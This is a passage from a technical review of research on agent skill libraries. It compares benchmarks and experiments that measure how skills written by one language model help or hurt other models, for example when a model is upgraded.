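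SkillLearnBench found a slightly different pattern, in which the smallest models wrote less useful skills but the largest did no better than the middle-sized ones. Averaged over its four methods, skills written by the smallest models led to success rates of 26.9% for Claude and 22.0% for Gemini. Skills written by the middle and largest models in both families led to rates between 31% and 32%. A library's owner therefore has little reason to assume that a stronger model will write a better library, and should test the one it writes.

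The gains in the extractor study may also depend on the harness. Most of its spreadsheet tests used a simple setup in which the model wrote Python code. Twelve combinations were repeated in Claude Code and Codex, with some different models, and the average gain was only 0.4 points.

Reading skills is a less reliable way to judge their usefulness than testing them. GPT-5.4 compared 151 pairs of skills and picked the more useful one 46.4% of the time, no better than chance. When the two skills' gains differed by at least 5 points, it was right only 15.8% of the time. It seems to have preferred polished general advice to the more specific warnings that helped.

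Huang and colleagues then found that the better skills tended to explain why a failure happens, give specific actions and name actions to avoid. When GPT-5.4 judged skills by these criteria, its accuracy rose to 73.8%, though the team seems to have derived the criteria partly from the same pairs. Adding the criteria to the extraction prompt improved results in all nine combinations of model and domain tested, by 1.55 points on average. In two of the nine, the model still did worse with the skill than without one.

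### How the author model leaves its mark

A library built from experience records the errors of the model whose experience it draws on. If GPT-5.4 tends to write formulas where it should write values, its trajectories contain that error, and a good extractor will add a warning against it to the library. Huang and colleagues found that skills helped GPT-5.4 on spreadsheets largely by correcting this habit. A model that already writes values would gain nothing from the warning, and it may have other weaknesses that the library doesn't cover.

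The same kind of advice can even lead a model to use a method it handles less reliably. Qwen3.5-9B usually edited spreadsheets by loading them as simple tables and writing them back. After reading a skill, it more often edited the file in place, which preserved the layout but required more complicated code. It made more mistakes in that code, and some of its scores fell.

One experiment resembles a model upgrade. GPT-5.4-mini extracted one spreadsheet skill from GPT-5.4's trajectories and another from those of Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest of the six models tested. The researchers then gave each skill to all six models. The skill from GPT-5.4's experience raised every model's score, by 1.8 to 9.5 points. The skill from Qwen3.5-9B's experience lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points and gave the other models mostly modest gains.

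This result suggests caution about passing a weak model's experience to a stronger one, but it comes from two skills in one domain. Much of the effect may also be due to how many successes the trajectories contained. GPT-5.4 solved 37% of the spreadsheet test tasks unaided and Qwen3.5-9B solved 14%, so the weaker model probably supplied far fewer examples of what works. In a separate test, skills extracted only from failures were consistently the worst. A later section covers larger experiments on weak-to-strong transfer, including GRASP.

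The choice of extractor also affects which steps are recorded. Two extractors processed the same spreadsheet trajectories from GPT-5.4 and produced very different skills. Flash-Lite's skill included a warning that formulas would remain uncalculated and an instruction to delete rows from the bottom up so that the remaining row numbers would not shift. It raised GPT-5.4's score by 14.7 points. GPT-5.4's own skill contained sensible advice to inspect the file, work out exactly what the task required and choose the simplest suitable method, but it raised the score by only 4.3 points.

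The author's omissions are harder to study because they leave no sign in the text. The extraction prompt in the study is limited to "non-obvious" patterns, and a model can judge what is obvious only from its own knowledge. SkillOpt's test will also usually reject advice that the target model already follows without being told, because adding it is unlikely to raise the model's score. The finished skill therefore covers the gaps in one model's knowledge and relies on the rest of that knowledge without stating it.

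None of these studies measured how much such omissions hurt performance after a change of model. They should matter most when a weaker model takes over the library, but a stronger model can also lack a habit that its predecessor had. Suppose the old model always copied a file before editing it. It would never have lost an original, so no failure would have prompted a lesson about backups. A new model without that habit could overwrite the original, and the library would contain no skill to prevent it.

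## Packaged agent skills and tests with and without them

Most methods for extracting lessons store them in their own formats. Anthropic's Agent Skills format, introduced on 16 October 2025, gave such lessons a common package that many products can now load. The format also made it easier to run the same task with and without a skill, and to repeat the comparison with other models.

### How an agent loads a packaged skill

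Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes how skills load in stages. When the agent starts, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. The rest of each skill stays on disk. If a description seems to fit the task, the model reads the body of that skill's SKILL.md. The body can refer to further files, which the model opens only if it needs them.

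Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF files. Its SKILL.md covers general work with PDFs and refers to a second file, forms.md, for filling in forms. The folder also holds a Python script that lists the form fields in a document. Claude can run the script without loading the code or the PDF into its context window.

An unused skill therefore takes up very little of the context window, but a model that fails to recognise a skill from its description never sees the instructions.

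Most public skills are simpler than the PDF example. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, downloaded about 767,000 skill folders and found that 59.9% contained only SKILL.md, a written lesson with a header. The median SKILL.md was about 1,200 tokens long.

### Adoption and the limits of a shared format

On 18 December 2025 Anthropic published the format as an open standard. Willison's *Agent Skills* (2025) lists the products then named on the standard's homepage: OpenCode, Cursor, Amp, Letta, goose, GitHub and VS Code. OpenAI's Codex followed on 20 December. An analyst quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic makes agent Skills an open standard* (2025) doubted that a single company could set such a standard. By November 2026, however, every major agent harness supported skills, according to *SkillBuffBench* (2026). *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one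 directory, skills.sh, grew from about 90,000 skills in early 2026 to more than 1.55 million in September.

The standard specifies the folder layout and the required header fields. Any harness that supports the standard can find a skill written for another product and show it to its own model. The model still has to recognise that the skill applies and carry out the instructions with the tools its harness provides. Even then, the skill helps only if the model would have done worse without it.

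A skill for Vitest, a tool for testing JavaScript code, illustrates this last condition. Without the skill, GPT-5.4-mini in the Codex harness installed the necessary software in only four of ten tasks and submitted untested code in the rest. With the skill, it installed the software every time, and its average score rose by 41 points. Han and colleagues also tried three other combinations of model and harness. These already installed the software in nine or ten of the tasks without the skill, and adding the skill did not consistently help them.

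Products also differ in how they implement the standard. Willison calls it "deliciously tiny" but heavily under-specified. One optional field, which lists the tools a skill may use, is marked experimental because support varies between agents. Li and colleagues note that Claude models have learned about the format in training, which could give them an advantage.

Agents can find it harder to pick the right skill from a large library. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang and colleagues gave agents between 5 and 100 skills to choose from. With 5 available, 29.6% of the skills agents used were the ones intended for the task, compared with 3.3% with 100 available. Task success did not fall correspondingly, partly because related skills could also help.

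### SkillsBench

SkillsBench measures how much agents gain from skills that people have selected as suitable for a task. Each task comes with written instructions, an isolated computing environment, curated skills and a program that checks the result. The instructions never name a skill, so the agent has to find the right one. Contributors may not include file names, commands or values that would give away the answer.

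The first version of *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven combinations of model and harness on 84 tasks and recorded 7,308 trajectories. Curated skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, to 40.6%. The gain was 51.9 points in healthcare and 41.9 in manufacturing, but only 6.0 in mathematics and 4.5 in software engineering. The team attributes the difference to training data, which contains less specialised procedure from fields like manufacturing. The agents did worse with skills than without them on 16 of the 84 tasks.

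A later version has more models and a revised set of tasks:

| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 84 | 87 |
| Combinations of model and harness | 7 | 18 |
| Average pass rate without skills | 24.3% | 33.9% |
| Average pass rate with curated skills | 40.6% | 50.5% |
| Average gain | 16.2 points | 16.6 points |
| Range of gains across combinations | 13.6 to 23.3 points | 4.1 to 25.7 points |
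| Tasks on which skills lowered the score | 16 | 13 |

The average gain hardly changed, although the later models did better without skills. The tasks had changed too, so this doesn't show that stronger models need skills just as much. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compared the current task set with an earlier 86-task version and found eight new tasks and changes to the instructions, skills or environments of some old ones. Reviewers also reject proposed tasks on which skills make no measurable difference, which tends to keep the average gain up.

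Comparisons within one version are more informative. The tasks, skills and harness stay the same, and only the reader model changes. The results include three pairs of successive models:

| Old and new model | Harness | Unaided score | Aided score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Claude Code | 22.0, then 30.6 | 45.3, then 44.5 | 23.3, then 13.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | OpenHands | 42.1, then 45.7 | 53.1, then 54.1 | 11.1, then 8.4 |
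| MiniMax M2.7 and M3 | OpenHands | 18.1, then 29.7 | 34.9, then 53.0 | 16.8, then 23.3 |

Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5 without skills and about the same with them. It may have learned some of what the skills teach, or it may have followed them less well, and the averages don't show which. MiniMax M3 improved on its predecessor both with and without skills, and it gained more from them. The pass rates in the last two rows have a margin of error of roughly five or six points either way, so M3's higher score with skills is clear, but the changes in gain could be due to chance. Even so, the three pairs don't support a general rule that each new model benefits less from existing skills.

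The harness affected the gain too. Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points from the curated skills in Claude Code and 11.1 from the same skills in OpenHands.

When skills lowered a score, they often directed the agent to a heavier method than the task required, or replaced an approach the model would have handled better on its own. On one such task, exam scheduling, the average pass rate fell by 7.4 points.

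All these results come from unusually good skills. Li and colleagues scored public skills for quality on a 12-point scale. The average was 6.2, compared with 10.1 for the skills in the benchmark.

### Skills written before the first attempt

SkillsBench also tested whether models could replace curated skills with ones they wrote themselves. In the first version, the model had to write down relevant procedures before starting each task. Across the five combinations tested, the average pass rate was 1.3 points lower than with no skills. Li and colleagues concluded that models cannot reliably write the procedural knowledge they benefit from reading.

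That conclusion is too broad, because the models wrote the skills before attempting the tasks. They could draw only on their training and the instructions, and a model gains little from reading what it could already produce. A library built from experience can also record what went wrong and what fixed it.

The later version of the benchmark doesn't remove this limitation. An agent writes the skills in one session, under an instruction not to solve the task, and the task is then attempted in a new session with only those skills. In the three combinations tested, pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with these skills than without any.

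Part of that loss was unrelated to how well the skills were written. In Claude Code, the agent sometimes used up its attempt writing the skill before it started the task. Li and colleagues examined 12 runs from Codex and Gemini CLI, and in 10 of them the agent never opened or mentioned the new skills. The losses of more than 11 points in those two harnesses are therefore hard to explain, because a skill the agent never reads should make little difference.

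Some of the skills were also wrong. One stated confidently that a 3D scan used millimetres, and agents that trusted it calculated a mass that was off by a factor of 1,000. (The team later changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading as well.)

Extraction studies answer the objection more directly, because their models attempt tasks before anyone writes a skill. Jiang and colleagues did this with a selection of SkillsBench tasks:

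| Reader model | No skill | Skill from five successes | Skill from five failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 50.8% | 72.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 74.3% | 41.0% |

Skills drawn from successful attempts helped both models a great deal, so models can write useful procedures when they have such attempts to work from. However, the attempts appear to have come from the same tasks that the agents then repeated, so the test probably overstates how much a library would help with new work.

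The results of Huang and colleagues, SkillEvolBench and SkillLearnBench show that the benefit is smaller and less reliable on new tasks. With experience, models write better skills than the SkillsBench result suggests, but these skills still fall well short of good human-written ones.

### SWE-Skills-Bench

SkillsBench starts with tasks and pairs them with good skills, while SWE-Skills-Bench tests whether published software engineering skills help. In the first version of SWE-Skills-Bench, which Wang, Yao and colleagues cite, 39 of 49 skills brought no gain.

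The enlarged version covers 98 skills. For each one, Han and colleagues had a model read the skill and a real software project, then write ten tasks that should call for the skill, along with tests to check the results. Agents attempted every task once with the skill and once without it, in four combinations of model and harness. In the runs with the skill, the harness loaded it at the start so the agent could not overlook it.

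The average score rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. Four skills had a statistically significant benefit, two were significantly harmful, and the other 92 had no detectable effect. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of 98 tests would look significant by chance, so significance alone is weak evidence for most of the six effects.

Two of them had large effects in all four combinations. One is for Viper, a library that reads settings in Go programs. All 40 runs with the skill used the library, compared with 20 of the 40 without the skill, and the average score rose by 17.7 points. The other, on asynchronous programming in Python, lowered the score by 17.0 points.

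Easy tasks only partly explain the lack of effect. In 2,711 of the 3,920 pairs of runs, the result was the same with and without the skill. Both runs passed every check in 1,313 of these pairs. In the other 1,398, just over half, both passed the same incomplete set of checks, so the agent had room to improve but the skill did not help.

A skill can do harm even when its content is relevant. In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write four files for GitHub's automation service in a folder called `ci/`. Without the skill, it passed all 16 checks. The skill contained a suitable template, but the template placed its file under `.github/workflows/`. With the skill loaded, the model put its files there instead of in `ci/` and failed 14 of the checks.

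Several differences help explain why SkillsBench found a gain of over 16 points and SWE-Skills-Bench found almost none. Software engineering had the smallest gain of any domain in the first version of SkillsBench. SkillsBench also selects its skills and tasks more strictly, and its agents score much lower without skills. The tasks in SWE-Skills-Bench include detailed requirements, which may leave a skill with less to add.

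The study also offers an early indication that skills that help one model don't consistently help another. Han and colleagues calculated the correlation between the skills' gains in each pair of combinations and found values from −0.11 to 0.21. A value of 1 would mean that the gains rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Even with the same model, Kimi K2.6, in both harnesses, the effect of 40 of the 98 skills changed direction.

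Random variation could produce much the same pattern even if a skill's value does carry over from one model to the next, because most of the measured gains were close to zero and each task had only one run per condition. Ruling this out would require repeating the test with the same model and harness and checking how closely the two sets of gains match. The Viper and Python skills suggest that some large effects do carry over, but the 41-point gain from the Vitest skill did not.

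### Changing the procedure while the model stays the same

Tests with and without a skill compare an agent that has a procedure with one that has none. To find out how much a procedure's content matters, researchers can keep the model and tasks the same and change what the agent has stored. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* with Recuris, a system that stores skills in the Agent Skills format and keeps a separate list of unfinished goals.

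In the main test, the model Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro handled customer requests for a simulated online shop. A second agent studied its failures on 16 tasks and revised the stored memory. On 86 other tasks, the success rate was 54.1% with the starting memory, which contained no skills, and 71.5% with the best of several revised versions. That version was picked by its results on the same 86 tasks, so its score is probably somewhat inflated. The final revised version scored 63.4%.

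The written procedures may not explain this improvement. The second agent could also change how the system tracked goals, when it showed a skill and how it checked that a goal was complete. When Yu and colleagues removed various skills from one of the revised memories, including all five of its procedure skills, the success rate changed by no more than 2.3 points, which is within the noise.

The timing of skills affected the score much more than their presence did. In a separate comparison on all 114 shop tasks, the system scored 82.0% with goal tracking and no skills. Showing the model the skills on every turn reduced the score to 65.6%, while showing the same skills only when it was about to take a matching action gave a score of 83.6%. A harness that loads the same skills differently could therefore change their value by more than many model upgrades would.

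A narrower test changed only the stored experience. When the model failed a task in a computer terminal, the second agent revised the memory for that task, and the model tried again. On one task that Yu and colleagues examined closely, the model succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts with no memory, 7 of 16 with the starting memory and 15 of 16 with the revised memory.

This is good evidence that changing written guidance can make the same model far more reliable at a task. But the revision was based on failures at that same task, which the team had singled out. Across all 56 tasks for which the system had learned a skill, the average success rate per attempt rose only from 17.4% to 21.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

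## Experiments that give one model's skills to another

Recuris changed what an agent had stored while the model stayed the same. Transfer experiments instead keep the stored skills fixed and change the model that reads them, which makes them the closest thing to a controlled test of a model upgrade.

### What to compare

In a complete experiment, the author model attempts a set of tasks, and a model or a person turns the results into skills. The researchers then freeze the library so nobody can adapt it to the new reader model. The reader attempts a different set of tasks, first without skills and then with the frozen library. The researchers also use the same method to make a second library from the reader's own attempts, and test the reader with it.

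We can't tell whether a better library was possible by comparing only with a run without skills, as the earlier example of two 5-point gains showed. Comparing only with reader-made skills can also mislead, because a transferred library that scores 5 points below the reader's own may be far better than no library or worse than none. Few studies include both comparisons.

### Claude Opus 4.6's skills in six other models

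In *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote skills for 85 SkillsBench tasks, one task at a time. One session of the model writes a skill package and uses it to attempt the task. A second session, which cannot see the skill, writes tests based on the instructions, the input files and the output, and explains any failures. When the output passes these tests, the harness repeats the attempt in a fresh environment and runs the benchmark's checker, which returns only pass or fail. If the attempt fails, the second session writes harder tests and the first revises the skill. The harness runs the benchmark's checker up to five times and keeps the best version of the skill.

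With the finished skills, Opus 4.6 passed 71.1% of the tasks, compared with 30.6% without them. The team then gave the same skills to six other models and ran each model three times.

| Reader model | Unaided score | Score with Opus 4.6's skills | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.6% | 65.0% | 35.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0% | 63.1% | 43.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.4% | 54.5% | 44.1 points |
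| Qwen3 Coder | 8.4% | 50.8% | 42.4 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.0% | 48.8% | 35.8 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4.9% | 43.1% | 38.2 points |

GPT-5.2 also made its own skills by the same process and scored 69.8% with them. Its retained gain is therefore:

(65.0 − 29.6) / (69.8 − 29.6) = 35.4 / 40.2 ≈ 88%

The ratio is fairly stable because its denominator is large. If the score with Opus 4.6's skills were up to 3 points higher or lower, the retained gain would still be between 81% and 96%. The other five readers never made skills of their own, so their retained gains are unknown.

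One of the skills helps explain why the library worked with so many models. Its task is to find a planet's orbital period, to five decimal places, from the dimming of its star. Opus 4.6 tried three versions of a standard method before switching to a method that models the shape of the dip more realistically. It also added a second, finer search and a check for false periods. The finished skill has 64 lines of instructions and 142 lines of Python containing nine functions. A model that calls these functions does not have to rediscover the method.

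The skills also gave the readers information they would otherwise have lacked. Opus 4.6 had background documents for the tasks when it wrote the skills, and it was prompted to include every rule from the reference documents. In a single run, giving Opus 4.6 the background material without any skill raised its score from 30.6% to 42.4%. If the material alone raised GPT-5.2's score by the same amount, and we counted that increase as part of its unaided score, its retained gain would fall from 88% to about 83%.

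Zhang and colleagues' results support the claim that once a strong model has worked out how to do a particular task, other models can follow its procedure on that same task. This is narrower than their own conclusion that the skills capture the reusable structure of tasks rather than the habits of one model.

### GPT-5.5's skills in four other models

The results in *SKILLREVISE* (2026) are less encouraging. In this method, GPT-5.5 writes a skill for a task and a model attempts the task with it. GPT-5.5 then revises the skill up to three times in response to what went wrong, and the system keeps the version that worked best.

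The transfer test used 57 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved. Each of four other models attempted them without skills, with the skills revised for GPT-5.5, and with skills revised for that model. The retained gains in the table are calculated from the reported counts.

| Reader model | No skill | GPT-5.5's skills | Skills revised for the reader | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 | 33 | 41 | 68% |
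| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 | 27 | 38 | 54% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 6 | 11 | 26 | 25% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 19 | 33 | 18% |

All four models solved more tasks with GPT-5.5's skills than with none, though Kimi K2.6's improvement of three tasks could easily be noise. All four did better still with skills revised for them.

GPT-5.5 wrote both sets of skills, so differences in writing ability can't explain the gap. The sets differ in which model's attempts guided the revisions, which suggests that much of a revised skill's value comes from correcting that model's particular mistakes. The researchers similarly suggest that the skills combine a reusable way of doing the task with conventions suited to one agent. Rewriting a transferred skill for a specific model, which a later section covers, might close part of the gap.

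The retained gains are rough because the design favours each set of skills in a different way. The tasks were ones GPT-5.5 had solved, so each of its skills had already worked at least once. The reader's own skills benefited from repeated attempts. The system stopped revising as soon as an attempt passed and recorded that attempt as the result, so the reader had up to four chances at each task with its own skills, but appears to have had only one with GPT-5.5's.

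The harness may also have contributed. In the main experiments, GPT-5.5 ran in Codex and the other models ran in Claude Code, so a skill revised for GPT-5.5 may have relied on tools or behavior specific to Codex.

These differences make it hard to compare the results with the 88% from CoEvoSkills. The content of the skills may also matter. One example in *SKILLREVISE*, a skill for speeding up a web application, tells the agent to measure where the delay occurs, make the smallest fix that addresses it, and rerun the failing test before the others. The model using it still has to find the fix, whereas the exoplanet skill supplies working functions and so leaves fewer chances for error.

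A model's unaided score poorly predicts how well it will use skills it didn't write. Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 each solved 16 tasks without help, but with GPT-5.5's skills Opus solved 33 and Kimi only 19. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper contrast with handcrafted skills, in tests where each model answered in a single call with no tools or retries. On data science tasks, the skills raised GPT-5.4's rate of complete success from 42% to 47% but lowered GPT-5.4 mini's from 43% to 33%.

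### When a transferred library makes things worse

A library can fail with a new model because it suits only the old one or because it was never any good. Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) describe one such failure in *OPENSKILL* but give too little attention to the second explanation.

The OpenSkill paper compared three methods of making skills for SkillsBench tasks. Its own method, OpenSkill, searches the web for documentation and for facts that can serve as checks. It writes practice tests from those facts and revises the skill until the output passes or it reaches the revision limit. It never uses the benchmark's checker while creating the skill. AutoSkill normally extracts skills from conversations and records of past work, but in this comparison it worked from the task instructions. Memento stores skills as text files and updates them from experience.

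The team gave the three libraries to Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 Coder, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large 3, all weaker than the model that wrote the skills. OpenSkill's skills transferred well and Memento's reasonably well, but the models scored lower with AutoSkill's skills than with none. Yan and colleagues suggest that AutoSkill's skills were too closely tied to the model that produced them.

The main results cast doubt on this explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 25.5% without skills and 24.7% with AutoSkill's skills, so the library gave no benefit even before it was moved to another model. A transfer experiment therefore also needs to report how much the skills help the model that wrote them.

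*A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (Feng, Wang and Sun, 2026) explains AutoSkill's weakness differently. In its experiments, AutoSkill tended to revise existing skills by adding general material, such as sections on the agent's role and objective, that had little to do with the failures it was supposed to fix. These additions could dilute the useful rules, whichever model reads them.

Further evidence on transfer may be hidden in the main results of the OpenSkill study. An appendix names Claude Opus 4.7 as the model behind AutoSkill, Memento and Skill Creator (Anthropic's skill for writing skills), although the transfer test describes the libraries as the work of Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.7 wrote these skills for both of the main test models, then neither reader was using its own:

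| Method | Gain for Claude Opus 4.6 | Gain for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill Creator | 9.2 points | 4.2 points |
| Memento | 4.6 points | −9.4 points |
| AutoSkill | −0.8 points | −13.8 points |

The three methods rank in the same order for both readers, but GPT-5.2 gained less or lost more in every case. With OpenSkill, where each model made its own skills, the gains were nearly equal, at 18.1 points for Opus 4.6 and 17.1 for GPT-5.2. The change of reader may have lowered GPT-5.2's results with the other methods, though GPT-5.2 also used a different harness.

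Making new skills for each model avoids that problem but takes tokens and time. OpenSkill used about 750,000 tokens and 39 minutes to create the skills for one task. An owner might reasonably keep a library with a retained gain of 88%, but might create a new one if the retained gain were 18%.

### Corrections to one model's mistakes

Feng and colleagues also tested whether a revision based on one model's mistakes helps other models. They started with an existing set of skills for ToolQA, a benchmark of questions that agents answer by using tools. When Qwen3-32B failed a question, their system, SkillPivot, looked for the point where useful work had turned into repeated or invalid actions. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B then continued from that point. If the larger model succeeded, it compared the two endings and made a small edit to the skill.

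For example, a model might search a table with a date in the wrong format, find nothing and give up. The successful continuation uses another format. The resulting edit adds advice to try another format, which could help any model that makes the same mistake.

Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all did better with the skills after one round of edits than with the original skills. This comparison shows that the edits transferred, but not how much the whole library added to each model's score without skills.

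The improvement may also have been small. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B's average score rose from 53.2% to 54.7% after the first round of edits and to 59.4% after six.

Some of the readers were stronger than Qwen3-32B, so corrections prompted by a weaker model's failures can help a stronger one. However, the larger Qwen model found the solutions and wrote the edits, so this isn't purely a transfer from weak to strong.

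### Skills drawn from several models' trajectories

If a skill corrects one model's mistakes, drawing on several models might make it more widely useful. Belikova and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of 382 workplace tasks covering six professional roles and 22 skills. Test accuracy was 73.1% with skills based on trajectories from several models, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% with skills based on a single model's trajectories, depending on the model.

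One possible reason is that comparing models helps separate problems with the task from the habits of one agent. If four models all misread the same date column, the problem probably lies in the data, and a new model is likely to need the warning too. A warning about writing formulas where values belong is useful mainly to GPT-5.4 if no other model makes that mistake.

A mixed collection of trajectories also covers more kinds of mistakes, so it is more likely to include those a new model will make. But the mixed trajectories came from all the models in the comparison, so they probably included some from the model being tested. Part of the advantage may therefore come from having skills made for that model. To find out whether a mixed library would help a newly released model, researchers would need to leave one model's trajectories out of the collection and test the skills on that model.

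The amount of experience may matter as well as its variety. In another experiment, Belikova and colleagues used a single model and compared skills developed from narrow and diverse experience. The diverse condition had five times the sample size of the narrow one. On test tasks, diverse experience produced a larger gain with three of the five methods:

| Method | Change from narrow experience | Change from diverse experience |
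|---|---|---|
| Hermes | −1.4 points | 18.0 points |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 0.4 points | 8.3 points |
| Memento | 0.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Memp | 2.5 points | 0.0 points |
| EvoSkill | −2.7 points | −3.9 points |

These are changes from the score with handcrafted skills. More varied experience seems to help only when the method can turn it into general advice.

Belikova and colleagues also found that trajectories from weaker models produced more transferable skills than those from stronger models, and suggest that imperfect attempts are more informative. This conflicts with the spreadsheet experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which experience from the weakest model lowered GPT-5.4's score. Both results could be right if failures show where guidance is needed and successes show what it should be. A weak model that sometimes succeeds would then be a better source of skills than one that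 hardly ever does.

### How closely the experiments resemble an upgrade

An owner who upgrades a model wants to know whether skills from past tasks will help the new model with future tasks. The four studies that tested a fixed set of skills with several models differ from this situation in important ways.

| Study | Skills made for the reader | Same tasks for making and testing skills | Author compared with readers |
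|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | For GPT-5.2 only | Yes | Similar to GPT-5.2, stronger than the other five |
| *SKILLREVISE* | For all four readers | Yes, and only tasks GPT-5.5 had solved | Stronger than all four |
| Yan and colleagues | None in the transfer test | Yes, but without using the checker | Stronger than all four |
| Feng and colleagues | None for the new readers | Partly | Failures from a smaller model, edits by a larger one |

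Testing skills on the tasks they came from can inflate the gains, as in SkillEvolBench. It probably inflates the retained gain too, because a model reading a skill can reuse a method, setting or piece of code that is right for the original task without adapting it to another.

In the ToolQA experiment, Qwen3-32B's score rose by 3.5 points on the first of six groups of questions after one round of edits based on that group. On the other five, it rose by an average of a little over 1 point.

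A skill can even become harmful when it is used for a different kind of task. Belikova and colleagues developed two versions of a PDF skill, one from project managers' tasks and one from data scientists' tasks. In their own roles, the project managers' version raised scores by 11.7 points and the data scientists' version by 6.2. Swapping them lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers used the skill to prepare summaries and data scientists used it to extract data, so advice that suited one purpose interfered with the other.

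Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills*, found much smaller gains than CoEvoSkills when models used their own skills on new tasks. They split each of six benchmarks into training and test sets, with more than three times as many tasks for testing as for training. In Claude Code, their method raised GLM-5.2's score by an average of 7.6 points and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by 9.5. In Codex, the average gains were 6.0 and 6.3. The gains in CoEvoSkills were around 40 points, though with different benchmarks and models.

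Gains of this size also make transfer harder to measure. If GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash exchanged skills, a 2-point error in either model's score with the other's skills would change the measured share of the gain that it retained by roughly 20 to 35 percentage points.

Such an exchange would also have to keep the harness fixed. On AutomationBench, one of the six benchmarks, GLM-5.2 without skills scored 20.8% in Claude Code and 42.2% in Codex, a bigger difference than any gain from skills in the study.

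A single figure for retained gain can also hide differences between the parts of a skill. Zhao and colleagues divide each skill into rules for planning and checking, advice for particular situations, guidance on tools, and scripts, and they report that these parts transfer differently. A new model might therefore benefit from a skill's script but little from its planning rules, or the reverse.

These experiments differ from an upgrade most in the direction of transfer, which was usually from a stronger model to a weaker one. The author was the stronger model in 13 of the 14 author-reader pairs that CoEvoSkills, SkillRevise and OpenSkill tested. In the other pair, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same unaided score. All six readers in CoEvoSkills were older than Opus 4.6. SkillOpt also transferred skills from GPT-5.4 to smaller GPT models. The next section covers GRASP and GraphSkillEvo,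 which test transfer to stronger readers that may already have the knowledge in an old skill.

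## Experiments that give older or weaker models' skills to newer or stronger ones

An upgrade usually passes skills from a weaker model to a stronger one, so results for transfer in the opposite direction don't show what will happen. A weaker model can benefit from a stronger model's skill because the skill contains information the weaker model lacks. A stronger model may already have the information in an older skill, or may follow that skill instead of a better method of its own.

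There is also reason to expect skills to transfer more easily to a stronger model. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe that the same skill can help a strong model a lot and a weak model little or not at all. They suggest this is because skills leave out steps, which a strong model fills in and a weak one omits. Their method compares the trajectories of a strong and a weak agent, finds where they diverge and repairs the skill for the weak agent. The skills repaired for the weak agent also helped the strong one. If missing steps are the main obstacle, a skill that works for a weak model should also work for a strong one.

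In most of the experiments, a stronger model does better with a weaker model's skills than with none. The results are much less consistent on whether it would do even better with its own skills.

### GRASP: three models exchange libraries

*GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) used MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which an agent looks up patient records on a test server and prepares new entries. The researchers built the skill libraries with eight of the benchmark's ten task types and held out the other two to test the agent on unfamiliar work.

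GRASP builds a library from failures. After each batch of tasks, a model sorts the failed trajectories by cause and proposes up to four edits, each of which adds, changes or removes one skill. The harness tests each edit by rerunning up to 36 earlier tasks, half of which the agent had failed and half of which it had passed. It keeps the best edit that brings a net improvement and breaks no more of the passed tasks than the current library does. The finished libraries contain about five skills on average.

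Each library comes from a single model, which both attempts the tasks and writes the skills. One of GPT-5.4's skills requires the agent to look up the patient by record number, read the server's own identifier from the reply and use that identifier in every later request.

The team froze the libraries and gave each one to the other models. In the table, the first figure is the success rate on new tasks of the eight familiar types, and the second is the rate on the two unfamiliar types. The transfer results are averages of three runs.

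| Author of the library | Read by gpt-oss-120b | Read by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Read by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No library | 40.6% / 8.7% | 54.2% / 18.1% | 45.1% / 1.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.8% / 56.3% | 79.7% / 36.1% | 72.4% / 51.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 65.6% / 57.8% | 71.4% / 41.7% | 69.3% / 58.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.0% / 77.8% | 76.6% / 71.1% | 85.4% / 80.6% |

In the case that resembles an upgrade, GPT-5.4 used a library written by gpt-oss-120b, an open model that fits on a single graphics processor. The library helped GPT-5.4 a great deal, providing 68% of the gain from its own library on familiar task types and 63% on unfamiliar ones. Moll and colleagues conclude that libraries written by weaker models consistently help stronger models less than the stronger models' own libraries do.

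So few comparisons are weak support for the word "consistently". On familiar tasks, the standard deviation between runs was 15.8 points with gpt-oss's library and 10.4 with GPT-5.4's own, so the 13-point difference could be chance. The 29-point difference on unfamiliar tasks is much less likely to be chance, because the standard deviations were only 2.9 and 6.7 points.

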